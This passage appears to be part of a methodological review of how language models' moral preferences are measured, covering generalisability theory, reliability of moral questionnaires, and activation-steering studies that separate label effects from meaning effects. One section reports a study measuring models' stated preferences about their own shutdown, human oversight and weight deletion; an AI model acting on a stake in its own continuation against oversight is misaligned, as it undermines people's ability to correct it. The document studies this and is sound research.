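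A margin can shift even when the rankings a model uses stay the same. Suppose a model follows a care-first ranking in 60 percent of cases and a loyalty-first ranking in 40 percent. The margin for care is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats. If an intervention swaps the two percentages, the margin moves to −0.41. The intervention has changed only how often the model uses each ranking, and a different prompt might have done the same.

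### Generalisability theory

A model's choices could be perfectly transitive in one question format but change in another. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to measure how much scores depend on such conditions. It treats each score as one sample from all the scores that equally acceptable conditions could have produced. The conditions that vary, such as the prompt or the question format, are called facets. A researcher measures the same things under many combinations of conditions, then estimates how much of the variation comes from each facet and each interaction.

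*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, distinguishes two summary figures:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\delta},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the real variation between the things measured. The error term in the generalisability coefficient $E\rho^2$, $\sigma^2_\delta$, includes only variation that changes their relative positions. The error term in the dependability coefficient $\Phi$, $\sigma^2_\Delta$, also includes overall differences in level, such as one prompt producing harsher ratings of everything. A researcher needs $E\rho^2$ when ranking models by loyalty and $\Phi$ when claiming that a model's loyalty exceeds some threshold.

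Both figures depend on which facets the researcher varies. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that agreement between two raters of the same essay task usually looks high because the task is fixed, so differences between tasks count as real variation instead of error. Similarly, asking a model one question a thousand times shows only how reliable its answers to that question are.

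### How much depends on the instrument

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the theory to what language models prefer for themselves. The study tested eight models on the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. It used five instruments, each run five times. One asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict its own choice. Two offered points with a growing downside and recorded when the model stopped collecting them; one described the downside in numbers and the other in words. The last asked the model directly for an exchange rate between outcomes.

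Three components of variance matter for how a model orders the outcomes.

| Component | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model × outcome | Differences between models that all instruments share | 0.0279 |
| Model × instrument × outcome | Differences between models that change with the instrument | 0.1963 |
| Residual | Differences between repetitions | 0.3279 |

Of the variation specific to a model, 87.6 percent changed with the instrument (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)). Some of this would appear even if the instruments were equally valid, because each one measures imprecisely. To see how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one set of preferences determined all the answers. This share averaged 27.8 percent in the simulations and reached at most 44.2 percent, well below the observed 87.6 percent.

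With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repetitions, the generalisability coefficient for a model's profile of preferences is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+\dfrac{0.1963}{n_i}+\dfrac{0.3279}{n_i n_r}}$$

Five instruments with five repetitions each give a coefficient of 0.348. One instrument used once gives 0.051, and repeating it indefinitely would raise the coefficient only to 0.124, because repetition does not shrink the second term. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repetitions each.

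Averaged over models, the forced-choice ordering of the outcomes correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices, at 0.01 with the numerical cost scale and at −0.29 with the verbal one. The near-perfect correlation is weak evidence of validity, since the two instruments use almost the same question. The negative correlation is uncertain because Hung wrote part of the verbal scale for the study and could not completely rule out having scored it in the wrong direction.

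The average also hides large differences between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, so five instruments were fairly consistent about which models accept it more readily, but it was zero for deletion of a model's weights.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to moral margins. The outcomes concern a model's own welfare, and its answers about that may be much less settled than its answers about cruelty or cheating. Hung also scored written answers, with reasoning switched on, rather than token probabilities. The calculation required complete data, so three of the eight models were excluded: Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a differently trained version of the same Llama model. Claude had refused 18 percent of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate item that could be scored, and 54 percent of Hermes's answers were malformed. The figures therefore come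 from the five models that answered readily.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that prompt variants are interchangeable only if they all measure the same construct, and keeps the task and answer format fixed for this reason. Hung changed both the task and the format. Choosing between two outcomes and giving up points to avoid one may measure different constructs, in which case low agreement between them doesn't show that either is a bad measure. Given the low agreement, though, reports shouldn't describe a forced-choice result as "what the model prefers" without naming the format.

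### Tests of moral questionnaires

Reliability tests of established questionnaires show more directly whether models answer moral questions consistently. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two scales that measure sexism and racism. They rephrased the statements, reversed the answer scale, or changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table shows their results, averaged over the 17 models.

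| Change | Sexism | Racism | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased statements | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Reversed answer scale | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Different punctuation | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Jung and colleagues accept the figures for rephrasing because most models fell within the range of the 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the scale changed about four in ten answers on the moral questionnaire, though it should have changed none. The measure is coarse because it counts a one-point move the same as a move from one end of the scale to the other. Some of the inconsistency is ordinary variation between sampled answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62 percent of its moral answers when the scale was reversed, and only 67 percent when the punctuation changed.

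For convergent evidence, the researchers checked whether three relationships known from people also appear in models. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Authority scores rose with benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.43), and fairness scores fell as hostile sexism rose (−0.37). All three correlations have the expected sign. With 17 models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and several of these models come from the same families. The test scores also did not predict how the models behaved in realistic tasks.

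In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of the vignettes for wrongness, averaged the ratings by foundation, and correlated the averages across models. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated positively with one another, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Care correlated strongly with authority and sanctity but not with fairness, although the theory groups care and fairness together. Kirgis suggests that all the companies train their models to avoid toxic output, whatever their other values.

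Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that some models probably rate everything more harshly than others. That would make all the foundations correlate positively. Forced choice removes this general harshness, but its scores sum to zero, so with six foundations the correlations must average −0.2. Researchers therefore can't tell from the raw correlations in either format whether care and authority are separate in models.

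### Convergent and discriminant evidence for shifts

All of these studies compare levels, meaning the scores of different models at one time. An intervention study measures changes within one model, and the two can differ in reliability. Suppose one question format adds 2 nats to a model's loyalty margin and another subtracts 1. The two formats give levels 3 nats apart, but they show the same shift if these effects stay constant. The formats could also give the same levels before an intervention that changes the margin in only one of them. Hung's 87.6 percent therefore doesn't mean that 87.6 percent of a margin shift depends on the format, and a questionnaire that measures levels reliably may not measure change reliably.

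Evidence about shifts needs its own comparisons, as in this example for loyalty.

| | Levels | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher compares | Many models, each measured once | Many interventions on one model, each measured before and after |
| Convergent evidence | Models with high loyalty margins also rate betrayals as more wrong | Interventions that raise loyalty margins also raise the wrongness ratings of betrayals |
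| Discriminant evidence | Loyalty margins do not predict how models choose between care and fairness | Interventions that raise loyalty margins leave choices between care and fairness alone |
| Main alternative explanation | Some models are harsher or more decisive in general | Some interventions make the model harsher or more decisive in general |

Choices between care and fairness make a good control because loyalty appears on neither side. A fall in the overall fairness score would be weak evidence that the model values fairness less, since a rise in loyalty forces other scores down. If only loyalty has strengthened, the margin between care and fairness should not change. If that margin doubles along with the loyalty margins, the intervention has probably made the model more decisive in general.

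A single intervention gives only one shift on each measure, which is too little to calculate a correlation. Running the same steering vector at ten strengths adds less evidence than ten independent interventions would, because all ten results share that vector's peculiarities. The researcher needs interventions with different targets, including some that should not affect loyalty, such as a vector for fairness and a random vector of the same length. If the random vector raises both loyalty margins and betrayal ratings, agreement between the two measures is not evidence of a change in loyalty.

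## How steering moves moral scores

Steering needs no retraining, so it is practical to run many interventions on one model. Several studies have used it to raise and lower moral scores. They give good evidence that the scores respond to something related to morality inside the model, but weaker evidence about which value changed.

### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

The most common recipe is the difference of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, such as descriptions of betrayals and descriptions of harmless oddities, and runs the model on each one. At a chosen layer, the researcher records the activations at the last token, where the model has read the whole prompt, and averages them within each set. If the averages are $\bar{\mathbf h}_A$ and $\bar{\mathbf h}_B$, the steering direction is

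$$\hat{\mathbf v}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_A-\bar{\mathbf h}_B}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_A-\bar{\mathbf h}_B\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length leaves a vector of length 1, which the researcher can multiply by any strength $\alpha$.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used this method for five foundations. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to help expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 per foundation, and contrasted each set with a similar number of conventional violations. The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as the opening words "You see", but keeps every average difference between them, including unintended ones. The loyalty vignettes were nearly three words longer than the conventional ones on average (14.7 against 11.9) and more positive in tone, so the loyalty vector may slightly reflect length and tone. It may also represent the presence of a betrayal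 more than concern about it.

The researchers added the vector at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, just before they read the answer probabilities, so it didn't affect how the model processed the earlier words. Andersen and Dichas added theirs at every token of the questionnaire prompt.

### Drawing a dose-response curve

A strength of 5 can be overwhelming in one model and negligible in another, because the typical size of the activations varies. Researchers therefore express strength as a fraction of that size:

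$$\rho=\frac{\alpha}{\bar r_\ell}$$

Here $\bar r_\ell$ is the average length of the activation vector at layer $\ell$. In Shi's study, a strength of 60 in a compressed Qwen model and a strength of 2 in Llama gave the same relative push, about 0.14.

To draw a dose-response curve, the researcher steers at several strengths in both directions, scores the model each time and plots the change from the unsteered score. *Tracing Moral Foundations* used seven strengths, from −0.20 to 0.20, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the change in score per unit of relative strength, and $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line.

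A nearly straight line is less remarkable than it looks. If $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, then for a small push

$$\Delta\text{score}\approx\alpha\,\mathbf g\cdot\hat{\mathbf v}$$

A small enough push along any direction, including a random one, changes the score roughly linearly. Scores read from probabilities also have no sampling noise. A straight line therefore shows mainly that the push was small. The sign and size of the slope are more informative, provided they can be compared with slopes from other vectors.

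### The strongest case that the scores track values

*Tracing Moral Foundations* has the broadest results. The researchers steered 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half post-trained. They read MFQ-2 ratings from the logits of the digits 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly as they strengthened its vector and fell when they reversed it, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90.

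Several details favour interpreting the effect in terms of values. The vectors came from descriptions of particular acts, while the test used statements about principles and character, so vectors that captured only the wording of the descriptions would have been unlikely to change the scores. The effect also appeared in base models, so post-training alone can't explain it. In four models, the researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many narrower features, to find the ten features most similar to each foundation's vector. Some of the care features in one Llama model, for example, responded to text about atrocities and suffering. Steering with the ten features had a larger effect than steering with the full vector in 17 of 20 cases.

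The hardest result to explain away comes from a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The theory doesn't use moral foundations such as care and authority, but people who put care above authority should tend to score higher on universalism and benevolence and lower on tradition and conformity. The researchers built a vector from care vignettes minus authority vignettes and steered the models with it while they answered the questionnaire. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76 percent of 84 combinations of model and outcome. The researchers subtracted each model's average rating from its answers before scoring, so a vector that raised every rating could not have produced this pattern.

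The evidence consists of ratings of single statements, not forced choices, so it doesn't show that a loyalty vector would make a model choose loyalty over care. For the main test, the researchers report each vector's effect on its own foundation but not on the other four, so a vector that made a model rate everything more highly could pass.

The figure of 68 out of 70 also depends on a search over layers. For each foundation, the researchers steered at every layer and kept the layer with the steepest slope among those that met their standard for linearity. A combination therefore counted as a success if at least one layer passed, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Small pushes have roughly linear effects anyway, and a random direction should raise a score about half the time, so random vectors might often pass the same test. The researchers did not steer with random vectors, so we don't know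 how often they would pass.

Some of the effects were small. The base version of Mistral 7B had an average slope of 0.13, so the strongest steering moved its scores by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The post-trained version had a slope of 2.62, so the strongest steering moved its scores by about half a point.

Transfer was uneven too. Steering towards care made models describe themselves as more liberal in only four of the 14 cases and less liberal in six, with little change in the other four, although the paper presents the results as extending to political ideology. On Schwartz's questionnaire, base Mistral moved in the wrong direction on all six outcomes. Two of those six outcomes are averages that include the others, so the 84 combinations amount to far fewer than 84 independent tests.

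### Random vectors

Shi's study measured a logit difference directly and, unlike *Tracing Moral Foundations*, included random vectors as a control. It compared the probability of words such as "acceptable" and "yes" with that of "unacceptable" and "no". At a steering strength of 40, the vector for the contrast between rule-framed and consequence-framed questions changed this difference by an average of 1.715 nats, ignoring the sign of the change. Two random vectors of the same length changed it by 0.778 and 0.640 nats.

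The real vector changed the odds of a typical answer by a factor of about 5.6, and the random vectors changed them by a factor of about 2. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so the random vectors' effect did not come from a small component along the rule direction. Pushing the activations in random directions was enough to change the answers, and without this control a researcher might have attributed the whole 1.715 nats to the content of the real vector. However, two random vectors give only a rough estimate of this background effect. Testing fifty or a hundred would show how often a random vector produces a shift as large as the real one.

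A direction that moves moral scores more than random vectors do is special, but the comparison doesn't show what makes it special. In Shi's data, steering in the positive direction made the model more accepting of both permissible and prohibited items, whether rule-framed or consequence-framed, as a vector for general leniency would.

Shi argues against that explanation with ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences point to opposite answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four to seven out of ten, while accuracy on the consequence-framed questions stayed at eight, although their logit differences rose by 2.61 nats on average. But a uniform push towards acceptance would also change only the answers close to the decision boundary, and Shi acknowledges that the consequence-framed answers may have been too far from it to flip. The paper's results also conflict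 on the direction of the effect. For permissible rule-framed questions at the same layer and strength, one set of results shows a shift of +2.03 nats and another shows −1.08.

### Non-moral items

Steering with a random vector helps to separate the effect of a vector's content from the effect of adding any vector at all. Non-moral items help to show whether steering changed moral answers in particular or all answers. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used them to set a threshold for the margin. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and measured the margin between permissive continuations ("acceptable") and restrictive ones ("wrong"). For each of 284 sentences, they computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on that sentence and on a close variant, such as "Lying to save face is morally".

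They then steered the model on neutral sentences about subjects such as the weather and the capital of France. Ninety-five percent of the resulting margin shifts were smaller than 0.078 nats, so they used that value as the threshold. A moral sentence counted as a success only if its margin moved further than that in the expected direction. The success rate was 20.1 percent at a steering strength of 1.2 and between 0.4 and 3.5 percent at the other five strengths.

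Even the best figure is probably too high. Liga and Yu set the threshold using neutral sentences steered at strengths of 1.0 or less, but the success came at 1.2, where neutral sentences might also have shifted further. At the strengths used to set the threshold, no more than 5 percent of moral sentences passed it. By definition, 5 percent of neutral shifts exceed it too, although that figure counts shifts in both directions. Liga and Yu also acknowledge that they chose the best strength using the same sentences they reported results on.

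Liga and Yu's results for small groups of neurons look far stronger. Nudging the five most responsive neurons in each of two late layers passed a lower threshold on every sentence, and reversing the nudge reversed the effect. But they had first tested each neuron on the margin and flipped its sign if it pushed the wrong way. Randomly chosen neurons might also do well if their signs were set this way, and they leave testing random and shuffled directions to future work.

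Neutral sentences are a convenient control, but they don't closely match moral forced-choice items. "Acceptable" and "wrong" rarely follow "The weather today is", so the margin compares two very unlikely words. Choices between two conventional violations are a closer match.

### From honesty prompts to moral dilemmas

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) tested transfer further from the training data. It trains a small adapter rather than using a difference of means. The adapter rotates some of the model's weight matrices, with a coefficient from −1 to +1 that leaves the model unchanged at zero. The training data were 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the model as honest or dishonest. Training pushed the activations in opposite directions at −1 and +1, and penalised the adapter unless the margin between the two answers also moved in opposite directions.

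Clark then tested the adapter on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. The Steering F1 score is higher when a method can steer the model toward both honesty and dishonesty. On Gemma 3 1B, the adapter scored 6.9 times as high as prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and steering vectors made by simple subtraction failed. None of the dilemmas appeared in training, so the adapter had probably learned more than how to respond to the training sentences.

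The ratio may overstate the advantage, because the comparison used short prompts and models often refuse instructions to be dishonest. Prompting scored zero on Qwen3 14B. Results also varied between training runs, especially in larger models. Clark tested only honesty, and without a second value trained in the same way, we can't tell from the dilemmas whether the adapter changed how much weight the model gives to honesty in particular or how willing it is to choose the less respectable option.

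### Vectors for competing values

The most direct test of specificity compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival value. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, did this for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply the theory and a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Another model then scored the steered free-text answers from 0 to 1 for how far they applied each theory.

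Prompting the model to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, moving the gap between them by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors instead moved both scores in the same direction. At the highest strength in the main experiment, each score differed by at most a few hundredths of a point between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, and in up to a third of cases the two vectors produced the same answer word for word.

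The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part $\mathbf s$ and a part $\mathbf d$ that distinguishes them:

$$\mathbf v_K=\mathbf s+\mathbf d,\qquad \mathbf v_U=\mathbf s-\mathbf d$$

If the two theory vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the part that distinguishes them accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. In the three models, it accounted for only 5 to 8 percent, so the cosine was about 0.84 to 0.90. The part they share closely resembled a request to apply some ethical theory, without naming one. A random vector lacks this shared part, so both theory vectors can easily outperform random vectors while having nearly the same effect.

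The test can detect differences. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone were less similar in direction, and each moved answers towards its own tone. The experiment was small, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and at most 32 situations. A probability margin might also show a difference too small to appear in written answers.

The foundation vectors in *Tracing Moral Foundations* could have the same problem. The care and loyalty vectors both subtract the average for conventional violations, so both include whatever distinguishes immoral acts in general from odd ones. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the common baseline:

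$$(\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{care}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{norms}})-(\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{loyalty}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{norms}})=\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{care}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{loyalty}}$$

The care-minus-authority vector in the Schwartz test has this form, which is another reason to give that test more weight than the main one. Shi's vector also directly contrasts two ways of framing a question. But such vectors can be weak. In Xu and Sun's models, the steering vector separated the two theories about a tenth as much as prompting did, no more than a random vector. At higher strengths, it achieved a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of prompting before the quality of the answers fell too far, while a random vector achieved at most an eighth.

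*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence for vectors built from activation differences. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. The researchers built steering vectors for 20 values and compared how similar each pair of vectors was with how close the two values are on the circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation was 0.46 for difference-of-means vectors, 0.51 for a version based on sparse features, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for vectors optimised directly on the model's outputs.

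Both kinds of vector made models choose the target value more often in two-option questions, and by similar amounts. A rise in the target score therefore can't show whether a vector has any of the structure the theory predicts. The difference appeared only when the researchers steered towards one value and tested the others. Vectors that matched the circle better tended to raise the scores of neighbouring values and lower those of opposing ones, while the optimised vectors had less predictable effects.

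These results are compatible with Xu and Sun's. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which removed the part the vectors share. They also removed each vector's average effect from the transfer scores. They found structure in what remained, but steering with an original vector also adds the shared part. The match was also weaker in the post-trained version of the model, where the correlation for difference-of-means vectors fell to 0.24.

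The separation between moral foundations is less certain. Abootorabi and colleagues found that vectors for foundations in the same family were somewhat more alike than those from different families. *Tracing Moral Foundations* found that loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14 models, and that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. Steering towards loyalty may therefore be hard to separate from steering towards authority in many models, even with carefully chosen vignettes.

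### When steering is too strong

Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian study shows that a vector can appear to raise loyalty while mostly making the answers more uniform. They built a vector from one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, and added it at layer 15. The table shows Gemma 4's scores on a scale from 6 to 36.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Highest minus lowest |
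|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 3.7 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 4.7 |

Steering towards loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised purity by 5.9 and authority by more than 8. Some spillover is reasonable, since the three foundations are also correlated in people. The last row is harder to reconcile with a change in values. Steering towards betrayal raised loyalty slightly and lowered care by almost 5 points, so loyalty rose relative to care whether the model was steered towards loyalty or betrayal. Steering towards betrayal also brought the model's profile closer to the Norwegian average, by a distance measure that accounts for how much people vary.

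The flattening was worse in other models. In two Qwen models, the five foundation scores ended up within 0.13 points of each other. In one Norwegian model, the number of distinct answers fell from four to two to one as the steering strength rose from 5 to 15 to 20. Andersen and Dichas used one pair of sentences, one layer, and a strength they had chosen on one model, so a better vector might have worked. Their results are a reason to be cautious about weakly constructed vectors, but they don't prove that loyalty can't be steered.

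A forced-choice test can distinguish flattening from a change in values if it includes pairs that lean in opposite directions. Suppose the model strongly favours care in one pair and mildly favours loyalty in another. The table gives the margins for loyalty, in nats.

| | Pair favouring care | Pair favouring loyalty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Loyalty gains 1 nat | −3 | 3 | 0 |
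| All margins halve | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The average margin rises in both cases, but the margin for the pair that already favoured loyalty rises in one and falls in the other. The researcher should therefore report the two groups of items separately. If steering moves the margins in both groups towards zero, the model is probably losing the ability to tell the options apart.

A check of general ability helps to find the strength at which this starts. *Tracing Moral Foundations* measured MMLU accuracy in 11 of its 14 models. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points at relative strengths up to 0.20, but it fell by as much as 5.2 points at 0.40. The check was uninformative for the post-trained version of Qwen3 30B, which scored 26.45 percent before any steering. That is close to guessing among four options, so steering could hardly lower it. The only two failures of the linearity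 test came from the same model, which suggests that its logits were a poor guide to its answers in this format.

Steering can distort moral margins even when MMLU accuracy stays stable, because closely matched moral pairs are easier to disturb than questions with a correct answer. The shape of the dose-response curve is another check. In Shi's study, the shifts grew steadily up to a steering strength of 60 but became irregular beyond that, probably because the activations had moved outside their normal range.

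Within the safe range, a smooth curve that is much steeper than the curves for many random vectors is good evidence that adding the vector changes the score. But a vector for leniency, general moral concern or an answer label could produce an equally smooth curve. The curve also doesn't show that the model relies on this direction without steering. Shi removed the rule direction from the activations and found almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. On neutral prompts, the strength of the direction was also unrelated to the style of reasoning the model used by default.

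## Whether steering moves the value or the answer label

Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from multiple-choice questions in which A always means "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". The researcher adds the vector, asks new questions with the same labels, and finds that C has become more likely. The model may now judge more behaviour to be expected, or the vector may only push it towards the letter C or the last position, where C always appeared. Either push would remain in the margin shift, although a constant bias towards a letter would cancel out.

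### Freezing the vector and moving the labels

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

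To build a vector from "taboo" (the source) to "expected" (the target), they took pairs of contexts like the engineer and the chef, and showed the model each one with the labels A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and averaged the differences. They built vectors from "taboo" to "normal" and from "normal" to "expected" in the same way.

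They then froze the vector, the layer, the position and the strength, and changed only which letter stood for which category. Three categories can take three letters in six ways, which leaves five new labellings. Let $\Delta s(o)$ be the change in the log-probability of letter $o$ when the vector is added. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the letter for category $y$ in the original labelling and $\pi(y)$ its letter in the current one. For target $y^+$ and source $y^-$, the two effects are

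$$\Delta m_{\text{meaning}}=\Delta s(\pi(y^+))-\Delta s(\pi(y^-))$$

$$\Delta m_{\text{label}}=\Delta s(\pi_0(y^+))-\Delta s(\pi_0(y^-))$$

Suppose we relabel the answers so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. For the vector from taboo to expected, the meaning effect is then $\Delta s(A)-\Delta s(B)$ and the label effect is $\Delta s(C)-\Delta s(A)$. In the original labelling, where A means taboo and C means expected, both effects are $\Delta s(C)-\Delta s(A)$, so we can't distinguish them without changing the labels.

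The table shows the results in nats, averaged over the four models and three vectors. Gao and colleagues first subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| A / B / C | Label effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
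| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original labelling, steering multiplied the odds of the target over the source by about 100. In the other five labellings, the label effect was between 3.00 and 4.13 nats, and the meaning effect was between −0.97 and 2.18 nats. The meaning effect was clearly positive only where "taboo" kept the letter A or "expected" kept the letter C. It was negative where all three categories changed letters, so the vectors moved the models away from the category they were meant to promote.

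A vector that added a fixed amount to each letter's log-probability would have an average meaning effect of zero over all six labellings, because each letter would stand for the target as often as for the source. The average therefore estimates how much of the shift really followed the meaning:

$$\frac{4.63-0.33-0.97+0.56+2.18+0.02}{6}\approx 1.0$$

By this estimate, about 1.0 of the original 4.63 nats followed the answers' meaning, which still multiplies the odds by about 2.8. The estimate is rough because the push towards the original letters varied somewhat between labellings.

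Another steering method had the same problem. It edits only the attention heads whose activations best predict the category. In the three models where it worked, the shift was 7.54 nats in the original labelling, but the meaning effect averaged only 0.6 across all six models.

### Letters, rows and differences between models

In these tests A was always in the top row, so the label effect could have been a row effect. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six labellings with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 versions of each question. They counted X and 1 as the counterparts of A, and likewise for B and C.

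| Model | Meaning effect | Label effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The label effect was larger than the row effect in every model. The models differed greatly in how far they followed the meaning. Steering moved Qwen's judgements by 2.20 nats but hardly changed Llama's, so the overall average of 1.0 nats describes neither model well.

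Replacing the answer labels weakened the label effect. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 nats with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. The vector mostly pushed the model towards the letters used to build it, and more weakly towards labels in the same position in other sequences.

The label effect was still larger than the meaning effect, at 1.46 nats against about 1.03, when Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the pairs that each model had answered correctly in all six labellings. They also excluded conditions in which a model could not match the labels to their meanings. These checks matter because the meaning effect had little chance to appear if the models could not follow the new labellings. Even without steering, their average accuracies were only 47 to 51 percent, where guessing would give 33.

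### Where the label effect arises

To locate the effect, Gao and colleagues steered at four depths with vectors of equal length. They measured it as the change in the difference between two probabilities, so their results are not comparable with the numbers above.

Halfway through the model, the meaning effect in the five new labellings was about 0.13 and the label effect was 0.07. At three-quarters of the depth, the label effect was 0.22 and the meaning effect was close to zero. But in the original labelling, the shift was larger at the later layer (0.31) than at the middle one (0.24). A researcher who chose the layer with the largest shift would therefore have chosen one where the vector mainly changed the model's preference between answer letters, regardless of what they stood for.

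The label effect also depends on where in the prompt the vector comes from. The original vectors came from the end of the prompt, after the model had read the options and the instruction to answer. When Gao and colleagues took vectors from the end of the scenario, before any options, the label effect fell by 98.3 percent, from 0.218 to 0.004. The meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so these vectors had very little effect of either kind. Lengthening them did not restore either effect.

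Most of the original vector's length had nothing to do with the label effect. For many prompts, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to the activations would most alter the logit differences between A, B and C. These changes lay mostly in a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. If the columns of $\mathbf U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the steering vector splits into two perpendicular parts:

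$$\mathbf v=\underbrace{\mathbf U\mathbf U^\top\mathbf v}_{\text{output-sensitive}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf I-\mathbf U\mathbf U^\top)\mathbf v}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The output-sensitive part made up only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3 percent of the label effect, while the remainder kept 1.0 percent. The remainder's meaning effect was only 0.006, so it barely moved the model's judgement.

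For comparison, the researchers built a vector of the same length only to change the letters' logits. Its label effect was 0.417, almost twice that of the steering vector. A vector can therefore cause a large shift in the original labelling without containing any information about social norms.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar fault in a logic test whose labels were words. A small Llama model answered "entailment" to every question, including those where the correct answer was "contradiction". They built a vector from the difference between its successes and failures, and steering a late layer with it made the model detect contradictions. But all the successes were entailments and all the failures were contradictions, so the vector also contrasted the two labels. When they applied it to 500 entailment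 questions, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

The timing of the steering also suggests that it moves the label. Adding the vector only where the model wrote its final label had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none. According to the paper's text, no steering strength avoids the damage, but one of its tables lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0.

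### Vectors that follow the meaning

Gao and colleagues got the opposite result on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions classified as bad, ok or good. Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the label effect in all five new labellings. The difference may come from the task, but they also changed the layer, steering Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through the model instead of three-quarters of the way through. On NormBank, too, vectors at half depth followed the meaning more than the label.

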